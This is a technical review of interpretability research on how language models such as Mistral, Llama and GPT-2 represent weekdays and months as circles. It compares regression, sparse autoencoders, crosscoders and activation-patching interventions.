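The evidence for months is less clear. One head at layer 19 goes from 0.40 to 0.66, where chance would add only about 0.05. But the head may not have computed the answer, because attention can also read the position it writes to, and an earlier MLP block may already have put the answer there. It is also unclear which model the head belongs to. Most of the heads listed for Mistral on weekdays are listed for Llama on months, and vice versa, so the model labels for one of the tasks are probably swapped.

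### What the regression can miss

EVR reverses the direction of a probe's regression. The Fourier probes in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, predict sines and cosines of a sum from the hidden state. EVR predicts the hidden state from such functions, so it also measures how much of the state they account for.

At layer 19 of Mistral, the listed functions explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, but the remaining 0.8 per cent was larger than the answer circle's own contribution, so it could hold another feature that matters just as much. That possibility counts against the claim by Engels and colleagues that once the functions explain most of the variance, they constitute everything that the hidden state represents. EVR also does not change the model's states, so it cannot show whether later layers use the circle.

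The method finds only the functions that a researcher tries. Functions of the answer take up six of the interaction's 36 dimensions, and functions of the difference another six. The other 24 are for functions of other combinations, such as the named day plus twice the offset. At layer 29 of Mistral, 11.5 per cent of the variance remained unexplained when Liao stopped adding functions.

Mistral's own answer is one function that might explain some of it. EVR used the correct answer for every prompt, but Mistral was wrong on 18 of the 49. In 13 of those, it gave the day just before the correct one, such as Thursday instead of Friday for four days from Monday. Such an error moves a point by only one place on the ring, so the circle for the correct answer can still fit fairly well. Regressing on Mistral's answers would show whether the hidden state represents the correct day or the day Mistral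 gave.

A more serious problem is that a wave in the raw sum can be mistaken for an answer circle. If Monday counts as 1, two days from Monday has the sum 3 and three days from Sunday has the sum 10, though both answers are Wednesday. A model that had added the numbers but not yet subtracted seven would represent these prompts differently. It might do so with a wave that repeats every ten, as Llama 3.1 8B does when it adds in base 10 before finding the day.

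Neither Liao nor Engels and colleagues consider hidden states that contain only a circle with a period of ten in the undivided sum, but the result is easy to calculate. After EVR removes the named day and the offset, an answer circle with a period of seven would explain 74 per cent of what remains. That is more than the 51 per cent in Mistral at layer 25, even though these hypothetical states do not represent the weekday. For months, the answer circle would explain 81 per cent.

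The Llama results may contain some of this. The calendar circle, the half-year circle and the odd–even split have periods of 12, 6 and 2, close to the base-10 periods of 10, 5 and 2. The odd–even split cannot distinguish the answer from the undivided sum, because subtracting 12 never changes whether a number is odd or even. EVR also finds an apparent answer circle in Llama 3 8B several layers before circular probes reliably find one in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the apparent circle around layers 18 to 21 may therefore be the undivided sum.

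A researcher can tell the two accounts apart by colouring the residuals by sum and comparing prompts that share a weekday. On a true answer circle with Monday at 0 degrees, every Wednesday prompt lies at about 103 degrees. With the period-ten wave, Wednesday prompts with a sum of 3 would lie at about 140 degrees and those with a sum of 10 between 72 and 107 degrees. Thursday prompts would lie between 126 and 181 degrees, so the two days would overlap. The very clear ring that Engels and colleagues describe at layer 25 of Mistral is evidence against a pure period-ten wave there. The much smaller circle at layers 19 to 22 still needs this check.

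## Sparse dictionaries within and across layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a large sample of hidden states, so unlike explanation via regression, it needs no list of functions to try. However, an SAE describes each state with single directions, so it splits a circle across several of them. Researchers have to regroup these directions within one layer, and then find the corresponding ones in the next.

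### Why a circle becomes many directions

An SAE consists of two matrices. The encoder $E$ turns a hidden state $x$ into thousands of activations, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder $D$ gives each activation its own direction and adds up the results. Engels and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises, summed over all hidden states, as

$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex).$$

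The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero activations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count, so training uses a smoother penalty instead, often the sum of the activations. Many versions also include constant terms and fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. A latent is one entry of $z$ together with its decoder direction.

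Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1. Activations cannot be negative, so an SAE could cover the plane with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Monday, at (1, 0), would activate one latent and every other day would activate two, with the activations adding up to 1.27 on average. An SAE could also use seven latents, each pointing at one day, so that each day activates a single latent with a value of 1. Both solutions reconstruct the days perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that two directions spanning the plane would both have to be active most of the time, so the penalty favours many directions in that plane.

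The saving shrinks as the number of latents grows. For points spread evenly over a whole circle, $n$ evenly spaced latents need an average total activation of $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ for perfect reconstruction. This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on such a circle and found that the SAEs tiled it more and more finely. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents were tiling the circle.

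They worry that a large SAE might use its latents on common shapes and miss rarer features. In their model, feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the available $N$ latents, and the SAE minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, but for a shape whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, each added latent reduces the loss further. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common shape took up so many of the latents.

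Weekdays are unlikely to cause this problem. Seven latents already reconstruct seven exact points, so more latents can only help with the scatter around them. Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs stopped tiling when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2. A likely reason is that each latent has a fixed threshold, so it responds to a wider range of angles as the radius grows. A latent that responds within 30 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5 responds within about 77 degrees at radius 2. The weekday shape in GPT-2 varies in radius, but Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real models waste latents in this way.

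### Putting the circle back together

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had already trained, with about 25,000 latents per layer. They trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. Their search for circles has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Group similar directions. The simplest version links two directions when their similarity exceeds a threshold and treats every connected set as a cluster. Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network of similarities into groups.
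3. Run the SAE on many hidden states with every latent outside one cluster set to zero, and skip the states on which no latent in the cluster is active.
4. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions and look for a shape.

Linking can group the latents on a ring even though those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. If seven latents lie in a flat plane, one pointing at each day, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three steps apart have −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links each day only to its two neighbours, but these links connect all seven days. A threshold of 0.7 would link none of them. The days are easier to link if their latents also share a common component. If that component is as long as the circle's radius, the two similarities rise to 0.81 and 0.05.

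Researchers can do step 4 by eye or with the two scores for irreducibility. For points $f$ in a plane with coordinates $a$ and $b$, the separability index $S$ and the mixture index $M$ are

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\ P\Bigl(\lvert v\cdot f + c\rvert < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Bigr).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the minimum runs over all rotations, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ sets the width of the band around a line in which $M$ counts points.

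An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M$, and neither is enough alone. A round Gaussian cloud has an $M$ of only 0.08, lower than the 0.22 of a perfect continuous ring, but its $S$ is zero because its coordinates are independent. Two features of varying strength that never occur together form two crossed lines. The points' coordinates depend on each other, but $M$ is at least 0.5 because half the points lie on one line.

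Engels and colleagues averaged each score over the planes of neighbouring principal components, from 1–2 to 4–5, and ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $(1-M)S$. The weekday circle ranked 9th, the month circle 28th and the year circle 15th. When they instead ranked each cluster by the worse of its positions on the two scores, weekdays came 8th, months 105th and years 12th, so the month circle's rank depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Because they had already picked out all three circles by eye, the ranking shows that the scores can narrow a search, but not that the scores would have found the circles on their own. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable shapes among the other clusters.

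### Whether a small group captures the whole shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* whether SAEs ever represent a shape compactly. They say that an SAE captures a shape if a fixed group of latents, no more than the shape has dimensions, reconstructs every point on it. Otherwise, the shape may shatter into parts covered by different latents that hardly overlap, or it may be diluted over many latents that overlap without forming a compact group.

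They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. One is that, for a shape in $k$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions must stay below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a plane. Seven latents pointing at seven days break this condition, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the solution that the sparsity penalty favours for weekdays. It also assumes an ideal way of choosing the activations, which a trained encoder only approximates.

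Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer active, the shapes shattered, and with many more they became diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents per state, and kept only the SAEs that explained over 85 per cent of the variance. None of the averaged results showed compact capture, in which a shape needs only about as many latents as it has dimensions. When they added latents one at a time, always choosing the most useful, the variance explained kept rising well past that number. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. On the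 weekday manifold, individual latents responded to individual days. SAEs that keep only the strongest activations divided the space by angle, while those that penalise the sum of activations divided it with straight boundaries.

These results raise a problem for clustering by decoder direction, because latents on opposite sides of a shape need not look alike. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire, using the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be +1 when latent $i$ is active and −1 when it is not. The model assigns a pattern of activity the probability

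$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct dependence between two latents after controlling for all the others. A group can show up through positive couplings, when its latents jointly capture a shape and fire together, or through strongly negative ones, when its latents represent separate days and exclude each other.

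In a test on days, colours and temperature, with three latents for each, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity failed to separate them. This seems to contradict the success Engels and colleagues had with decoder similarity, but the test is too small to settle the matter. On a flat ring, the latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday have similarities between −0.90 and −0.22, so clustering would join them only through the latents for the days between, which the test left out. The two studies also used different models and SAEs. When Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising search without labels, they recovered temperature, colours and political bias, but they do not list weekdays among the shapes they found.

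In their framework, many tilings fit the same shape equally well, which also helps explain why SAEs trained with different random starts learn different latents. SAEs from different layers can differ for the same reason. One layer's dictionary may cover a circle with seven latents, while the next layer's covers the same unchanged circle with four, or with seven in slightly different places.

### Matching dictionaries from different layers

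The most direct way to link two layers is to pair up their latents. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 without using any text, by looking for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the weights of paired latents. Because hidden states grow with depth, they first multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's activation threshold, which puts the weights on the scale of the states.

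Balagansky and colleagues checked the pairs by having a language model compare written descriptions of the latents. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The early pairs still fired together to some extent, so the matching there had not failed completely. The researchers suspect that it was poor because the early SAEs differ too much in how many latents they activate. Matching also became less accurate when they chained it over longer distances.

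Pairing latents one-to-one between dictionaries causes a particular problem for circles. If one dictionary uses seven latents for the weekday circle and the next uses four, at least three of the seven must be paired with latents outside it, even if the circle has not changed.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured persistence without requiring every latent to have a match in the next layer. They used the same family of GPT-2 SAEs as Engels and colleagues, and compared decoder directions in neighbouring layers with random pairs of vectors. Between layers 0 and 1, latents that fire on a single word and its variants scored 10.7 standard deviations above chance, while the others scored 4.0. The most persistent pairs, more than 50 standard deviations above chance, mostly responded to proper names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and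 "Scott".

A latent that detects only the word "Monday" could persist in this way, and seven such latents, one for each day, would not necessarily form a circle.

The largest break was between the first two layers of GPT-2, where about 87 per cent of the latents in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1, compared with 16 per cent between layers 1 and 2. This fits the earlier finding that number probes from the middle layers fail at the first layer. But Cho and colleagues count a match as close when the cosine similarity is above 0.3, which allows an angle of up to 73 degrees. Neighbouring days on a flat ring are 51 degrees apart, so Monday's latent in one layer could count as a close match for Tuesday's in the next.

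Their results for Gemma 2 2B show that the criterion is loose. In its later layers, more than 95 per cent of latents had a match, yet the 50 leading directions of neighbouring dictionaries had an average alignment of only about 0.5 out of 1. The choice of SAE also matters, since deleting a latent disturbed later layers more with one family of SAEs than with another, for the same words in the same Gemma models.

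### One dictionary for all layers

Training a single dictionary on every layer avoids the need for matching. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) treated the hidden states from all layers as separate training examples for one SAE, so each latent has the same direction at every layer. Since the residual stream keeps what earlier layers write, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

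For a single token, however, latents were often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance of a latent's activity over layers was about a hundred times greater when measured across many tokens than for one token. Latents stayed active over more layers in larger models. Lawson and colleagues also translated the states into more similar coordinates before encoding them, but this changed little.

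With this method, it is hard to tell why a weekday latent would switch off. If the circle tilts by 60 degrees, latents in the old plane receive half their former input, and latents in the new plane may take over. But a latent can also switch off while the circle stays in its plane. These SAEs usually keep only the 32 strongest activations, so if other parts of the state grow, the latent can drop out of the top 32.

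A crosscoder removes the requirement that a latent keep its direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one set of activations from all the layers together and give each latent a separate decoder direction, $d_{i,\ell}$, at each layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell E_\ell h_\ell + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \sum_i z_i d_{i,\ell} + b_\ell.$$

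Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\rVert^2 + \sum_i z_i\sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell}\rVert.$$

Two layers share a latent when the same inputs activate it, even if its direction differs between them. The lengths $\lVert d_{i,\ell}\rVert$ show in which layers the latent is present, and the angles between its directions at different layers measure how much its direction changes.

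Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a good deal of structure. But it needed about twice the computing power to reach a given loss. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even at layers where the latent stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not carry these features unchanged. They also found signs that MLP blocks give many features a new direction without otherwise changing them.

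Both measurements can mislead when applied to the weekday circle. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled every layer before training, so a circle of constant radius would seem to fade as the rest of the stream grows. The angles also don't distinguish between different movements of the circle. Each of seven weekday latents turns by 51 degrees whether the circle's plane tilts by 51 degrees into new dimensions or the plane stays fixed and the ring turns by one day within it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at all seven directions together.

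The profile can also overstate how many layers a latent depends on, as Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. To measure how widely a latent spreads, they divided the sum of its decoder lengths over the layers by the largest one, which gives 1 for a latent at a single layer and 8 for one that is equally strong at all eight. The average was above 7. They then removed one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input, recorded how much the latent's activation changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest. This average was only about 2. For example, if removing one layer changes an activation by 80 per cent and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10 per cent, the result is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

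A crosscoder can therefore read a feature at one layer and write it at eight. A broad profile shows where the feature can be predicted, but doesn't show that the crosscoder detects it at each of those layers. The problem may be less severe for the original crosscoders, because Demou and colleagues left out the penalty on decoder lengths, so spreading a latent over more layers was not penalized.

Their remedy builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors and blanks out each layer at random during training, with a probability of 5 per cent. The average dependence roughly doubled, but only with both changes. Reconstruction error fell by 25 to 50 per cent. On six classification tasks, the average score for Gemma 2 2B rose from 51 to 73 with both changes and to 82 with shared factors alone. Most of the improvement in classification therefore came from the shared factors,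 not from wider dependence on the layers. Blanking also rewards latents for drawing on several layers, so the increase in dependence is partly a product of training rather than a property of the model.

A latent with wide dependence would not necessarily help with the circle either. One example latent from Demou and colleagues fires on many different US states and cities. A similar latent for weekdays would fire on all seven, so it would indicate that a word is a day but not which one.

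### Predicting the next layer's latents

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's latents to predict the active latents of the next layer. Training starts at the last layer, which has to reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, the method decodes the active latents into a predicted next state, encodes that state with the next layer's dictionary, and compares the result with the latents actually active there.

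Kaneko and colleagues measure how closely two layers correspond by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder, which gives a weight from each latent to every latent in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links carried 55 per cent of a latent's total weight, compared with 37 per cent for crosscoders and 23 per cent for ordinary SAEs. They also followed the strongest links from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for positive evaluations kept a clear successor throughout, a latent for reported speech split into one for content and one for attribution, and a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

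Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the scores alone can't show that the latents are meaningful, because the method trains for this kind of correspondence. They put more weight on interventions. Across eight models, deleting the strongest latents increased the KL divergence of the output distribution by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.185 for SAEs trained to preserve the output.

Concentrated links are a poor goal for latents that form a circle. Suppose that seven weekday latents lie on a flat ring that does not change between layers, and that each encoder direction equals its decoder direction. Monday's link to itself has a weight of 1, but its links to Tuesday and Sunday have weights of 0.62, and those to Thursday and Friday have weights of −0.90. The measure ignores signs, so Monday's link to itself gets only 22 per cent of the weight within the ring. Kaneko and colleagues also calculate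 an effective number of targets, which is 6.2 in this example. It would be 1 for seven unrelated directions that persist just as perfectly, so the ring's lower concentration is due entirely to its shape.

### The weekday ring in transcoder features

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) breaks the MLP blocks' computation into latents, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher tested whether CLT features make the weekday ring cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The researcher took the measurements from the last token at layer 20 of 26, so the experiment tested the answer circle.

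The days formed a ring in calendar order in the raw hidden states, in the CLT features and in the model's output probabilities. At first the CLT features seemed to separate the days much better, because cosine similarities between days were close to 1 in the raw states and far lower in the CLT features. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out that a CLT's constant terms can remove a mean that all the states share. The researcher then subtracted the mean in all three cases, found that most of the difference disappeared, and published a correction.

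A smaller difference remained in the similarities between days. Only neighbouring days had positive similarities in the CLT features, while Friday, Saturday and Sunday grouped together in the raw states. The days were no more evenly spaced in the CLT features. With even spacing, each step from one day to the next would cover 0.143 of the loop. The steps ranged from 0.046 to 0.254 in the raw states and from 0.088 to 0.280 in the CLT features, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in both.

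The ring itself is also unsurprising, because the experiment computed the CLT features by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix and adding a constant. Unless an activation function follows, this step can stretch or flatten a ring but cannot change the order of the days around it. The experiment also used only one layer, so it does not show whether the CLT's links between layers preserve the circle.

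### When the latents match but the circle does not

All of these methods link individual latents, but a circle is a relation among several, so the links can hold while the circle changes. For example, each day might have a latent of length 1 made of two parts. One part, of length 0.9, belongs to that day alone and is at right angles to everything else. The other, of length 0.44, places the day on a ring in calendar order. At the next layer, the individual parts stay the same, but the order around the ring becomes Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

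Each latent is still most similar to the same day's latent at the next layer, with a similarity between 0.64 and 1, compared with at most 0.19 for any other day's. The calendar circle is gone, although PCA shows a ring in the first two components at both layers, with the days in a different order. The table compares this case with two others in which the latents lie on a flat ring and have no individual parts.

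| Change between layers | Similarity to the same day | Monday's best match | Order of the days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring is reordered, individual parts stay | 0.64 to 1.00 | Monday, at 1.00 | Lost |
| Ring tilts by 80° into new dimensions | 0.17 | Monday, at 0.17 | Kept |
| Ring turns by one day in its own plane | 0.62 | Sunday, at 1.00 | Kept |

With a cut-off of 0.3, all seven latents in the tilted ring would count as lost, although the circle is intact. In the ring that turns, every latent perfectly matches one for the wrong day. A crosscoder would avoid both errors because it links latents by when they fire. But it would also link the seven latents correctly in the reordered case, so its links would not show that the circle was gone.

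Comparing the seven latents as a group reveals the difference clearly with RSA, but much less so with CKA. In the reordered case, RSA between the two layers is −0.5, the same as for two bare rings in these orders. CKA is 0 for the bare rings but rises to 0.87 here because the large individual parts dominate the score.

The studies that assemble groups have not followed them through the layers in this way. Bhalla and colleagues group latents only at layer 19. Engels and colleagues cluster each dictionary separately, although they use the plane of their Mistral group for interventions at neighbouring layers. The methods that link layers score latents one at a time, except for that of Cho and colleagues, who compare the leading directions of whole dictionaries without singling out any concept.

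A crosscoder already contains most of what a group test requires. A researcher could find the weekday latents at one layer, collect their decoder directions at every layer, and rebuild the hidden states from those latents alone. The principal angles between the resulting planes would show whether the circle rotates from layer to layer, and the distances between the days would show whether they stay in order. Removing one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input would show which layers the latents depend on.

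Even then, the crosscoder would follow the circle at only one token position, because it computes its activations from the layers at that position. It could trace the input circle at "Monday" or the answer circle at "is", but not the attention step that moves information about the day from one token to the other.

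## Interventions on the weekday circle at different depths

Researchers test whether a model uses the weekday circle by moving a hidden state from one day's position on the circle to another's and checking whether the answer changes to match. Repeating the test at each layer shows how far into the model later layers still use the day information at that token. These tests show that the circle has a clear role at the token that names the day. At the last token, in the most closely studied model, the calendar circle seems to appear only after the model has computed the answer in another form.

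### Moving the named day

Engels and colleagues intervene on the hidden state at the day's own token, one layer at a time:

1. They reduce the hidden states from the 49 weekday prompts to their first five principal components. These five directions are the rows of a matrix $W$.
2. They fit a circular probe $P$ that sends the five components to the named day's point on the unit circle.
3. They take the average hidden state $\bar x$ of all the prompts and shift it until the probe reads the new day's point, $y$.

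The new state is

$$x^* = \bar x + W^\top P^+\bigl(y - PW\bar x\bigr),$$

where the pseudoinverse $P^+$ gives the smallest change in the five components that moves the probe's output by a given amount. The published formula subtracts $\bar x$ itself from $y$, which is impossible because $\bar x$ has 4,096 numbers and $y$ has two. The term to subtract is the probe's reading of the average state, $PW\bar x$. With this correction, the probe reads exactly $y$ from the new state.

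Setting the rest of the state to its average removes any other trace of the original day, which might interfere with the new one. It also removes the offset from this token, but the last token can still get it from the word "Two".

Engels and colleagues made every possible change of day in every prompt, for a total of 294 changes at each layer. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer, so a more negative average means a stronger effect.

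Three other interventions served as comparisons: copying the whole hidden state from a prompt that names the new day, copying only that state's first five components, and replacing the whole state with the average. Copying the whole state sets a practical upper limit. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the circular intervention came close to that limit, especially for weekdays, and usually did better than copying five components.

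The comparison with five components is not quite fair, because patching only those components leaves in place anything else in the state that identifies the original day. The near-match with whole-state patching is more informative because it shows that, at this token, a point in a plane is enough for the later layers to identify the day in the prompt. They may not need a circle, since seven points in another arrangement could identify the days just as well. None of the baselines uses a plane in which the days come in a different order.

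In a further test at layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues placed the state at 100 different angles and at radii from zero to twice the normal radius. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the angle encodes the day.

The intervention's effect fades at about layers 15 to 17, when attention copies the named day to the last token. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, as steering at the day's token stops working, steering at the answer position begins to work. It never succeeds before layer 18 but succeeds 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. Their method adds the full difference between two days' average states, which can extend outside the circle's plane, so it shows where the model reads the day but does not isolate the circle's effect.

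### One plane at two layers

Engels and colleagues took two planes from layer 8 of Mistral, one from a circular probe and one from a sparse autoencoder, and intervened in each plane at layer 8 and at neighbouring layers. This directly tests whether the circle stays in the same plane across layers. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Plane from layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
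|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Sparse autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 6, the fitted probe's value was near zero, so it had no more effect on this measure than deleting the named day would. If the intervention erased the day and wrote nothing in its place, the logits would depend only on the offset. Across all 294 changes, each answer is the original as often as it is the new one, so the average difference would be exactly zero.

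The probe did best at its own layer but failed two layers away, while the other plane worked at both layers. This is probably because a good direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature lies. Suppose the day adds $s$ to the first coordinate of a state, while the offset adds $3c$ to the first coordinate and $c$ to the second. The best probe subtracts three times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the offset and leaves $s$. To raise this probe's reading by 1, the intervention formula adds 0.1 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.3 from the second. A real change of day that raised the reading by 1 would add 1 to the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged.

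A later block that cancels the offset in the same way would pick up the full change, while a block that reads only the first coordinate would pick up a tenth of it. The fitted probe can therefore depend on how the day and the offset happen to mix at layer 8. The autoencoder's directions are more likely to follow the direction that encodes the day itself, because they have to reconstruct hidden states from a billion tokens of varied text.

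The autoencoder plane result is good evidence that later layers read the day from those two directions, but weaker evidence that Mistral's own circle already lies in that plane at layer 6. Even if the circle lay elsewhere at layer 6, the residual stream would carry a point written into the plane forward to layer 8, where the following blocks could read it. Intervening at a later layer is a stricter test, because it works only if the remaining blocks still read the old plane. Engels and colleagues report that at every layer they tried, the autoencoder plane did only slightly worse than a probe fitted to that layer, which supports a stable plane over a few layers around layer 8.

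### Where the answer appears in Llama 3.1 8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces the calculation at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts are questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", similar questions about months and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". The offsets run up to two full cycles, which gives 98 weekday questions.

They first patched whole hidden states between pairs of prompts. The offset reached the last token at about layer 15. When they copied the last token's state at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", Llama usually answered Saturday, two days after Thursday. Such patches changed the offset and kept the named day 81 per cent of the time. Patching the named day at its own token stopped working after about layer 17, and the answer appeared at the last token around layer 18. The model therefore seems to combine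 both inputs at the last token.

Whole-state patches cannot separate the named day from the offset once both are at the same token. For this, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small subspace that holds one variable. If the $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patched state is

$$h = h_o + R\bigl(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\bigr),$$

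where $h_o$ is the state in the prompt that receives the patch and $h_c$ the state in the other prompt. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's weights fixed, until the patched model gives the answer that a change in the chosen variable should produce. For the named month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

The table shows how often the patched model gave the expected answer at layer 18. The first two columns of results come from just before that layer's MLP block and the last from just after it.

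| Task | Named day, month or hour (first number in sums) | Offset (second number in sums) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP block, success in changing the named month alone dropped by about 80 percentage points. An answer suddenly replaces the inputs here, which suggests that the block combines them. The high weekday scores warrant some caution because Llama answered only 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, and the researchers drew thousands of training and test pairs from those 70. Most of the questions in the new test pairs had therefore already appeared in training pairs.

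DAS also doesn't determine the shape of the representation, because the weekday subspaces have eight dimensions, enough for seven days in any arrangement. Circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues were used to look for the calendar circle. They recovered the input circle at the day's own token throughout the layers, but they didn't reliably find the answer circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available.

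This delay depends partly on the probes, which use only the first five principal components. Explanation via regression found the answer circle in Mistral outside the leading components, so these probes could miss a weak circle at layer 18 of Llama. Their failure shows that the circle is not prominent when the answer first becomes available, but does not by itself show that the circle is absent.

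### Adding before converting

The researchers propose that Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February. If so, the state after layer 18 should hold much the same information for "six months after August" as for "6+8=". They tested this by patching between the two kinds of prompt, using the combined DAS subspaces for both tasks.

Copying the state for "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make Llama answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40 per cent of such patches at layer 18 gave the expected answer. For months, the rate was comparable to Llama's ordinary accuracy. Llama answered with a month instead of 14, so the later layers must have converted the sum.

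Patching in the other direction is stronger evidence against a calculation on the calendar circle. When the researchers copied the state for a month question into an addition prompt, Llama output the sum of the month's number and the offset in over 60 per cent of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but Llama output different numbers for them. A circle with a period of 12 puts 3 and 15 at the same point, so it could not have represented this difference.

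The 60 per cent includes cases where Llama added 100, giving 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the month states lack a hundreds digit because calendar sums never need one.

The state often held the correct sum even when Llama gave the wrong month. For questions such as "twenty months after October", 63 per cent of patches from wrongly answered prompts still produced the right sum (30 in this example). Llama had apparently done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

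Llama's ordinary errors fit this account, at least for months. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68 per cent for sums up to 24 and to 31 per cent for larger sums. If it rotated around the calendar circle, it should be able to work out four months after November as accurately as four months after January.

The same argument is weak for weekdays. With Monday as 1 and offsets up to seven, Llama answered 20 of the 21 questions correctly when the sum was 7 or less and 25 of the 28 when it was larger, a difference too small to mean much. Accuracy dropped sharply only for sums above 14, where it was 25 per cent.

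Llama's apparent numbering of the days also complicates the weekday evidence. Patching weekday states into addition prompts gave results that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. The same numbering worked reasonably well for patches in the other direction. Weekdays may differ from months in this respect because they have no standard numbering in ordinary writing.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

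Llama also represents numbers on circles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's account of the same work for general readers, illustrates this with 6 + 8. A number's position on each circle is its remainder when divided by the circle's period. On the circle with period 2, 6 and 8 are both at 0, and so is their sum. On the circle with period 5, they are at 1 and 3, and their sum is at 4. On the circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8, and their sum, 14, wraps around to 4.

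These three circles determine only the last digit of a number, which isn't enough for the weekday task. If Monday is 5, a sum of 6 means Tuesday but a sum of 16 means Friday. The model must get the rest of the number from somewhere else, perhaps from circles with longer periods.

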